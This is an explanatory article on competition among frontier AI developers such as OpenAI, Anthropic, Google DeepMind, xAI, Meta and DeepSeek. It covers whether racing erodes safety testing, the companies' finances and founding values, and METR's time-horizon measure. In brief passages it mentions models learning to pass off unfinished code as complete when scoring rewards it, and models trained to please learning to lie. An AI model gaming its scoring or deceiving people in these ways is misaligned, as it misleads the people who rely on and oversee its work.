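# Competition between AI developers with different values, and whether it makes them less careful

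## What is the race between AI developers, and who is in it?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for the same customers, researchers, computer chips and investors. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Each releases a stronger model every few months. Most of them accept that the technology could do grave harm, but people inside and outside the industry disagree about whether competition makes the companies less careful.

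A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training rather than by writing rules. A model's capability is what it can do. This is separate from how safely it does it, and a developer can improve one while neglecting the other.

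### From training to release

Work on a new model starts with pretraining. For weeks or months, the developer runs a vast amount of text, code and images through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the material better. Precautions at this stage include filtering instructions for making pathogens out of the data and guarding the parameters against theft. Skipping these precautions saves effort but not much time, because the speed and number of chips determine how long pretraining takes.

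In post-training, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its answers and reinforces the better ones. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that can hold a conversation or write software. Much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. The scoring can also teach bad habits. If code that only looks finished gets full marks, the model will produce more of it, and a developer in a hurry may put off fixing the problem until the next model.

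Then staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks, and for unintended behaviour. Developers gain most from rushing this step. The expensive training is over and the product could go on sale, so each week of testing costs a week of sales, and a bad result may mean more training. The developer can shorten the tests, run them on an earlier version of the model, or give outside specialists days when they asked for weeks.

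Many developers use a model internally before they sell it. This can begin while tests are still running, and it has commercial value. Google's engineers submitted over 35 percent more code written by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) once they had the company's newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, and they had to undo nearly a third less of it, according to company figures in Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding, robotics and enterprise* (2026). Outsiders see little of this internal use, so a developer that supervises its own agents loosely doesn't immediately lose customers.

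A developer can release a model gradually. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that Google gave Argon only to selected cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026, and that it took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access before release. Google put the model on general sale on October 13. It said it had evaluated the model for risks including malicious use and misalignment under its Frontier Safety Framework. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The company writes these rules and can change them. Some developers instead publish open weights, the model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run or change the model. They cannot recall it afterwards, so they have to do any testing first.

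### What makes it a race

An AI race is competition in which each developer gains by being ahead of the others, so speed itself is valuable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in June 2026 that there is "a race to deliver the best technology and build the best business," according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

One possible outcome is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their precautions in response to one another until all are less careful than each would like. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), describes how this happens. One company trims its safety tests to release sooner. This improves its prospects at its rivals' expense, so they trim their tests to keep up. If two firms each cut a planned three months of testing to one, both launch two months early and neither gains on the other,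 but their customers get less-tested products. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all would gain from restraint but each would lose by being the only one to show it.

Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which rivals raise their precautions because customers, staff or regulators reward the safer company. A bank that wants a model to handle its accounts has good reason to prefer the supplier with fewer accidents, but it must be able to tell which supplier that is. Grey and Segerie doubt that most customers can, and expect them to choose by features and performance. They contrast this with the drug industry, where companies also hurry to be first but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators won't let them sell a medicine without extensive trials, and a harmful one brings ruinous damages. Doctors and insurers also prefer drugs with a good safety record.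 In 2025, AI developers had few such incentives. The American scheme that Google joined for Argon is voluntary, so it is much weaker than a drug licence.

### How far it resembles an arms race

Competition between AI developers is usually compared to an arms race between states, and the comparison fits in two respects. First, relative position matters. A fleet of twenty warships may be plenty until a neighbour has forty, and a leading model is hard to sell at a premium once a rival has a better one. Second, each side reacts to the other. In the *Financial Times* commentary *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia traces the push towards ever more powerful models to the personal and ideological split between OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

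Unlike armies, AI developers have customers who can leave. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months. Anthropic could lose many of them after a serious failure.

Unlike opposing armies, some competing AI developers own shares in each other. Google's parent company, Alphabet, competes with Anthropic and holds nearly 10 percent of it, while Amazon holds close to 11 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). It also bought Anthropic shares in November, as did the chipmaker Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI too. These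 investors profit whichever company wins. Their stakes do not give them the means to slow either one down, and the shares that Alphabet and Amazon hold in Anthropic carry no votes.

The companies also draw on the same small group of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earlier led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and more than 200 former employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have founded their own companies, according to The Indian Express. People take their know-how with them when they leave, which makes it hard for a company to keep a long lead.

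Companies are subject to courts and regulators, while states have almost no authority above them. Anyone injured by a product can sue its maker. A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose its risks, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks" to society. But competition law limits what companies may agree with their rivals, whereas states may sign treaties with theirs. The military comparison fits American and Chinese developers more closely, since they share fewer owners, courts and regulators.

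### The competitors in December 2026

| Developer | Newest leading model or model family | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | ChatGPT subscriptions; AI services for businesses, including the coding tool Codex |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude for businesses, above all for writing software |
| Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet) | Gemini 4 Argon | Advertising and cloud computing; Gemini by subscription and to software developers |
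| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Advertising; the personal assistant Muse, by subscription and to software developers |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Grok | Grok subscriptions, within a rocket and satellite internet company |
| Chinese open-weight developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM | Paid access and cloud computing around models whose weights are free |

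The developers in these rows are less distinct than they were a year or two ago. OpenAI built its name on a consumer chatbot, but its president, Greg Brockman, says most of its revenue now comes from business customers, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports. That puts it in direct competition with Anthropic. Meta used to give its Llama models away, but it keeps the weights of Muse Wonder to itself and charges up to $200 a month for the best version, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. The strongest open-weight models now come from China and trail the leading closed models by some months.

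The leading developers' models are close in ability. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives the mid-October scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 56, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Argon 53 each. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. With only five points between the four companies, a delay of a few months can move the leader to last place among them.

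### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and much of it came from customers who use its models to write software, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter.

OpenAI's recent results show how far sales depend on the latest model. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but GPT-6.2, released in November, had a lukewarm reception. Annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* account published by Hindustan Times, relies on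 unnamed insiders, who blame GPT-6.2 for much of the stall. The model can hardly explain all of it, since sales had been flat since the end of September, before its release.

The same figures suggest that the first developer to arrive does not take everything. OpenAI opened the market with ChatGPT in 2022 and says that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, yet a younger company that once trailed it now earns more. A lead in AI has so far been valuable but short, so a developer that spends longer on testing may lose the months in which its model would have been the best on sale.

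Both companies have also promised to spend money they do not yet have, and they can do so only if their sales keep multiplying or investors keep funding them. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, fifteen times its annualised revenue. OpenAI is in the weaker position. In the most recent quarter it made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*.

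Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on June 8. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Altman denied that the two companies were racing to go public.

Anthropic was the first to go public. It sold shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO on record. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, fell as low as $73.85 within a week, and then climbed to a record $122.18 on December 3. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts the company's value that day at roughly $1.63 trillion. That figure appears to leave out staff share options, which the $1.5 trillion included. With them, the December 3 price implies a value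 of about $2.2 trillion.

OpenAI has not gone public and now aims to do so in the first half of 2027, but it has set no date. In September, Altman called an IPO this year "ill-advised" because the company needed more time for safety and alignment, according to *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026). Money probably also played a part. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was considering a delay to hold out for a higher valuation.

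OpenAI has also found it harder to raise private money, partly because of Anthropic. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and tried to finish before Anthropic went public, but some investors wanted to see how the market priced Anthropic first. By December 1 OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had not closed the round.

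NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff in a December 3 memo that the company would go public and its business figures would come under closer scrutiny. He wrote that most projects should therefore aim to pay off within about six months. Grey and Segerie had warned of this kind of pressure a year earlier, arguing that companies that must show quarterly results have little room for safety work that takes months or years. Anthropic has been listed for just over two weeks, too short a time to tell whether shareholders will change how long the company tests its models.

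## What does each developer believe, and who backs it?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree that AI could be catastrophic. In May 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They disagree about the main source of the danger and about whom to trust with the technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were started partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead at the time.

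### The founding quarrels

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Two years later Hassabis met Elon Musk and warned him that AI could become an existential threat, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Musk put money into DeepMind soon afterwards. Google bought the company in 2014. Musk quarrelled over safety with Google's co-founder Larry Page, and says Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

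OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a campaign document about OpenAI's later restructuring, reproduces the email. Altman proposed a kind of Manhattan Project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He, Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI that December.

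Musk left OpenAI in 2018. According to OpenAI, he had asked for control of a planned for-profit company and the other founders had refused. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft.

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Dario later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. He hoped rivals would copy whatever worked.

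In 2023, Musk accused OpenAI of having become a "closed source, maximum-profit company" aligned with Microsoft, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. That July he launched xAI with engineers hired from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. Sutskever joined other OpenAI directors in dismissing Altman in November 2023, regretted it within days, and left the company in May 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence.

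None of these founders displaced the company they objected to. Google kept building AI after OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI kept going after Anthropic was founded, so each new company added a competitor for the same chips and researchers. In its defense, Anthropic can point out that it published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one within nine months.

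### OpenAI: wide access and early release

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman now puts most emphasis on who controls it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, with one in which people everywhere have it, and promises to get general AI to as many people as possible. *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company's three current goals are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They published it on the day OpenAI announced its IPO filing.

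OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sorts possible failures into misuse by people, AI that acts against human intentions, and disruption of society, with effects as severe as a permanent loss of human thriving. OpenAI does not give a numerical estimate of the danger.

OpenAI's strategy is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early so that society and the developer learn from their use. The company reasons that if AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers should practice for it by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. If AGI arrives gradually, each model is similar enough to the next that developers can learn about the next one by releasing the current one, and they learn less by holding it back. OpenAI now expects gradual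 progress and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Altman calls the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced.

This doctrine suits a company in a race, because it treats early release as part of being careful. It could still be correct, but only if mistakes show up in use and do limited damage, and the developer has time to fix their causes before the next model. Competition shortens that time. The public also learns little from a model that a company uses only internally.

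Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed both the history and the conclusion. He had worked on the GPT-2 release, and said that releasing it in stages was iterative deployment and a sensible response to what people knew then. He also argued that the new account biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. This dispute over the burden of proof matters because a developer will wait longer to release a model if it has to show that the model is safe than if it only has to find no evidence of danger.

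OpenAI's need for money has changed its stated mission. The company has said that serving everyone requires hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually require trillions. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, it said its goal was to help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026). By 2024, it had cut its mission statement to one sentence that did not mention safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, told Fortune that the omission will make it hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety.

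The nonprofit continues as the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26 percent of the business after a restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* sets out the Foundation's first commitment, $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work on making society resilient to AI. The Foundation is meant to keep the company focused on its mission, but its wealth rises with the company's share price, so it also gains when OpenAI wins customers.

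### Anthropic: careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic puts more emphasis on danger when it explains why it exists. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and that the founders were not confident it would go well. It also argued that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably, and that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy systems they can't trust.

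Anthropic's founders considered three cases for how hard AI safety might be, without committing to one. In the optimistic case, existing methods are nearly enough, and the remaining dangers are misuse and social upheaval. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic's job is to find and spread the methods. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and raise the alarm so that the world stops building such systems. The founders added that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so Anthropic should act as if the pessimistic case may be true until it has good evidence otherwise.

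From this, the founders argued for building frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticise another's answers, work only on large models. And nobody will believe a warning that large models are dangerous without tests on such models. The founders conceded that safety-minded research might speed up the technology it is meant to make safe.

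In one example of restraint, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. This showed that a developer can withhold a valuable model for months, but that doing so doesn't keep similar products off the market for long. Anthropic also topped the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with holding back to avoid setting the pace.

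Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, his notes on the founders' essay, that the essay hardly discussed incentives. He argued that founders, funders and staff would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a promise to resist it needed more justification than Anthropic gave. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

Amodei has since written more about power and geopolitics. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million people in a single data centre, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He then lists what a national security adviser should fear: they could have hostile aims of their own, terrorists could use them, a dictator or a company could use them to seize power, they could wreck the labour market, or the speed of change could destabilise the world. He rejects the view that AI will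 inevitably seek power, which he thinks rests on neat theory that experience with training AI doesn't support. But he thinks a real risk remains, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

Amodei wants democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips, which would give the democracies a lead of a few years, and to use part of that lead to build more carefully. He also wants law and industry standards to restrain the race between companies inside the democracies. He says American policymakers have largely rejected both measures, which leaves Anthropic competing under the conditions it wanted to change.

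### Google DeepMind: science and international rules

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he talks about AI mainly as a tool for discovery. Altman and Amodei put more weight on its effects on business and jobs, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Hassabis's colleagues Dragan, Shah and others name drug discovery and climate change among the problems AGI could help with, and misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks among its dangers. They say even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously.

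Hassabis describes the race more bluntly than most of his competitors. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he writes that the field is "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that advances are outpacing understanding. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems if they take enough time, but says they aren't currently taking it. He proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the government, to test frontier models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of sale in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, and he hopes it would lead to shared international standards.

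Hassabis had made a similar argument before. He told Axios in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules for AI have "to be international," or nations will compete instead. He believes that one developer, or even one country, achieves little by holding back alone, so his strategy relies more on everyone acting together than on DeepMind acting by itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected the objections in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, noted that the proposal had no plan for what to do once a test finds a dangerous model. He also complained that Hassabis's phrase "experts disagree" obscures the dispute, which is over whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 percent or at least 50 percent. Others pointed out that tests before release don't cover models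 a company keeps for its own use.

DeepMind also has an owner, Google, and spent years negotiating for more independence from it before giving up in 2021, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the time. Mowshowitz says that Hassabis sold the company on condition that the military would not use its work, a condition Google has since abandoned. On August 5, 2026, three weeks after his essay appeared, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory, according to Bonk (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the change followed delayed models and a string of departures. In September Google and DeepMind opened an institute where their own and outside researchers can discuss the larger questions about AGI, according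 to Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. It is unclear how far Hassabis's views on slowing down still guide product decisions.

### xAI: truth-seeking

Musk said in 2023 that he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe." His AI company, now a division of SpaceX, still uses the slogan. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes the company's purpose as accelerating human scientific discovery, which is close to DeepMind's stated purpose.

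A political complaint sets xAI apart. Musk accuses other AI companies of training "woke" bias into their models, and told Fox News that ChatGPT leans liberal, according to Dezeen. He thinks this is also a safety problem, because a model trained to give approved answers learns to lie. He also argues that a truly curious model would want to keep humanity around because people are more interesting than empty planets. His concern about lying has some merit, since alignment researchers also worry about rewarding pleasing answers over true ones. But curiosity is a weak basis for safety, because a curious system might find people interesting without caring about their welfare, as a biologist might with lab mice.

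Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, and has put the chance that it will annihilate humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He also runs xAI, and his best guess in December 2025, quoted by R&D World, was that "xAI and Google will vie for primacy."

Few people could overrule Musk. xAI began as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good, but CNBC later found that it had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, with a mission, as Musk put it, to "make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX states in its *S-1/A*, a document for investors, that Musk can decide any matter that needs shareholder approval.

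Some AI developers make deals that strengthen their competitors, whatever they think of one another's values. Musk is hostile to his rivals but still trades with them. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres, according to the filing quoted in the forum thread *SpaceX S-1*. That comes to roughly $45 billion over three years. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, Bonk reports.

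### Meta, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek

Meta's position has changed the most. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He said that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults, that wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions running open models at scale can defend against smaller attackers. He also said that giving models away cost Meta little, because it didn't make its money by selling access to them, and freed it from depending on a rival's platform.

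A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He said that unnamed rivals instead want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it releases openly. Now that Meta sells access to its best model, the business reason he gave for openness in 2024 no longer holds, but the safety argument is unaffected. For a long time, Meta's leaders were more sceptical about the danger of AI than those of any other large developer. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous."

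Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, tried to stay out of the race to release products. Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced in June 2024 that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing before that. They said this would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so SSI still faces pressure to reach superintelligence quickly.

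It also gives up the feedback that OpenAI values. Sutskever has acknowledged this, and in November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something earlier, partly because people need to see powerful AI to take it seriously. By then SSI had raised about $3 billion from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia, and Gross had left for Meta.

DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up and funded DeepSeek in 2023. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Liang said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that a company's lasting asset is its team. He described publishing models as more cultural than commercial, because it earns respect and attracts talent, and said that China could not remain a follower forever. When DeepSeek released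 its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it let anyone use or modify the weights.

Liang has said little in public about catastrophic risk. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and expected AI to take over most jobs within 10 to 20 years. DeepSeek's strategy conflicts with Anthropic's. Amodei wants export controls to hold Chinese developers back so that American ones can be careful without falling behind. Liang named the chip embargo, rather than money, as his main problem, and DeepSeek has worked hard to train good models with fewer chips.

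### Effective altruism and accelerationism

Two movements have supplied much of the argument around these companies, and some of the money. One is effective altruism, which William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found it, defines as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources," and then acting on the answer. Its early followers gave mostly to global health. Many turned to AI because they believed that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that extinction would prevent them all from existing. On this view, even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. That conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to people who don't yet exist, and on whether anyone can tell which actions lower the risk.

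Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared online in 2022. Its name parodies effective altruism, and its followers reject that movement's caution. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos. He argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour the growth of intelligence and that people should help it along. In their founding notes, he and his co-authors say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." The investor Marc Andreessen made a more conventional case in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, which lists Beff Jezos among the movement's patron saints. He argues that technology cures disease and ends poverty, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

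The movements disagree about whether competition is dangerous. Effective altruists who work on AI mostly think it is, because the developer that takes the fewest precautions may win the race. Accelerationists see competition as a protection, because many competing systems keep any one company or government from taking control. Altman's wish to spread power widely resembles the accelerationist argument, but he also calls for an international body that could slow development.

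Some of the people behind these ideas have direct links with the developers:

| Backer or adviser | Known for | Link with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype; funds research on extinction risk | Early investor in DeepMind; led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Co-founder of Facebook; main funder of Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker close to effective altruism | Invested in Anthropic's first round |
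| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy; married to Daniela Amodei | OpenAI director from 2017 to 2021; joined Anthropic's staff in 2025 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX; effective altruist donor | Led Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety, which has received Open Philanthropy grants | Adviser to xAI from its launch |
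| Marc Andreessen | Author of the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Joined Meta's board in 2008; his firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and SSI |

These investors had different aims. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and said it expected the partnership, which included a board seat for Karnofsky, to do more good than the money. Anthropic sold Bankman-Fried non-voting shares, which FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold in 2024. Andreessen's firm has backed developers with quite different beliefs, as one would expect of an investor seeking returns.

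These donors led Anthropic's early funding rounds, which raised about $700 million. Its share sale in November 2026 raised more than a hundred times as much, from investors who mostly have no connection with effective altruism. The movement now influences Anthropic more through people and habits of thought than through money. In 2023 Anthropic created a trust to elect some of its directors. The trustees own no shares in the company, and one of the first, Zach Robinson, soon afterwards became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

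Anthropic's leaders nevertheless reject the label "effective altruist." Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Her brother Dario criticizes both accelerationists and safety advocates for not offering people something inspiring to fight for. Altman has called effective altruism "an incredibly flawed movement." By contrast, Musk recommended MacAskill's book about the long-term future in 2022 as a close match for his philosophy, and a year later he founded a company to compete with OpenAI. People who share a philosophy can evidently make very different decisions about whether to build AI.

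Tallinn has come to doubt the approach he funded. After OpenAI's directors fired Altman in 2023 and took him back within five days, Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the episode showed that voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism are fragile, and that the world should not rely on them.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Altman made this argument about Google in 2015, and OpenAI put a version into its Charter, where it holds that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it must be at the cutting edge. Anthropic calls its own existence a calculated bet: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. The argument needs several premises, and they are not equally strong:

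- Others will build powerful AI at about the same time whether or not this developer takes part.
- At least some of them will be less careful, or will put the technology to worse use.
- Being at the frontier lets the developer change the outcome, by arriving first, by finding safety methods that others adopt or by influencing the law.
- The developer will stay more careful than its rivals under commercial pressure.
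- Its entry does less harm, by speeding everyone up, than its carefulness does good.

The first premise is much easier to defend in 2026 than it was when the founders relied on it. Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," and he is probably right, because the leading models are so close in ability. In 2015 and 2020, far fewer teams could have done the work. GPT-3, Amodei's own project at OpenAI, showed the rest of the field how much a model could gain from size alone, so founders who acted on the belief that AI was inevitable helped to make it inevitable.

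The last premise gets the least attention. Suppose two careless developers each have a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if they win the race. A careful newcomer joins them, with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins and a one in three chance of winning. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls from 15 percent to just under 12. But if the added competition makes everyone hurry, and this adds four percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk rises to nearly 16 percent. The newcomer is still by far the safest developer in the race, but its entry has made a disaster more likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows that being more careful than one's rivals isn't enough to justify joining the race.

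The usual reply is that every developer can make the argument. OpenAI made it against Google, Musk has made it against OpenAI, and American companies make it against China. They cannot all be the most careful. Some developer must be, and its claim would be true, but outsiders cannot identify it from the argument, because a careless company would say the same thing. The argument also turns evidence of danger into a reason to go faster, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the worse it seems to let a rival have it. How strongly a developer feels this depends on how bad it thinks a rival's success would be, a quantity called enmity in formal models of the race.

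Amodei applies the argument differently to companies and to countries. He thinks companies in democracies could be restrained by a law that applied to all of them, so for them the argument shows only that quitting alone is futile. But he thinks no agreement with authoritarian states would be enforceable. Hassabis and Altman still call for international coordination. If they are right that it is possible, the argument is much weaker for countries too.

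A developer that sincerely believed the argument would also have to accept that if a more careful project were ahead, it should stop competing and help. OpenAI promised in its Charter to do this if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Altman did not repeat the promise in the principles he published in April, although he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other developers to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI has never named a rival that would qualify, and because it judges which projects share its values, it may never have to name one.

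## What do executives and advisers say about the speed of progress and the pressure to release?

Several heads of AI companies say that the technology is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, and that they can't slow down unless their rivals do too. Outsiders can partly check the first claim, because independent groups measure how fast AI is improving.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. It rates each model by its time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

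P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish in minutes.

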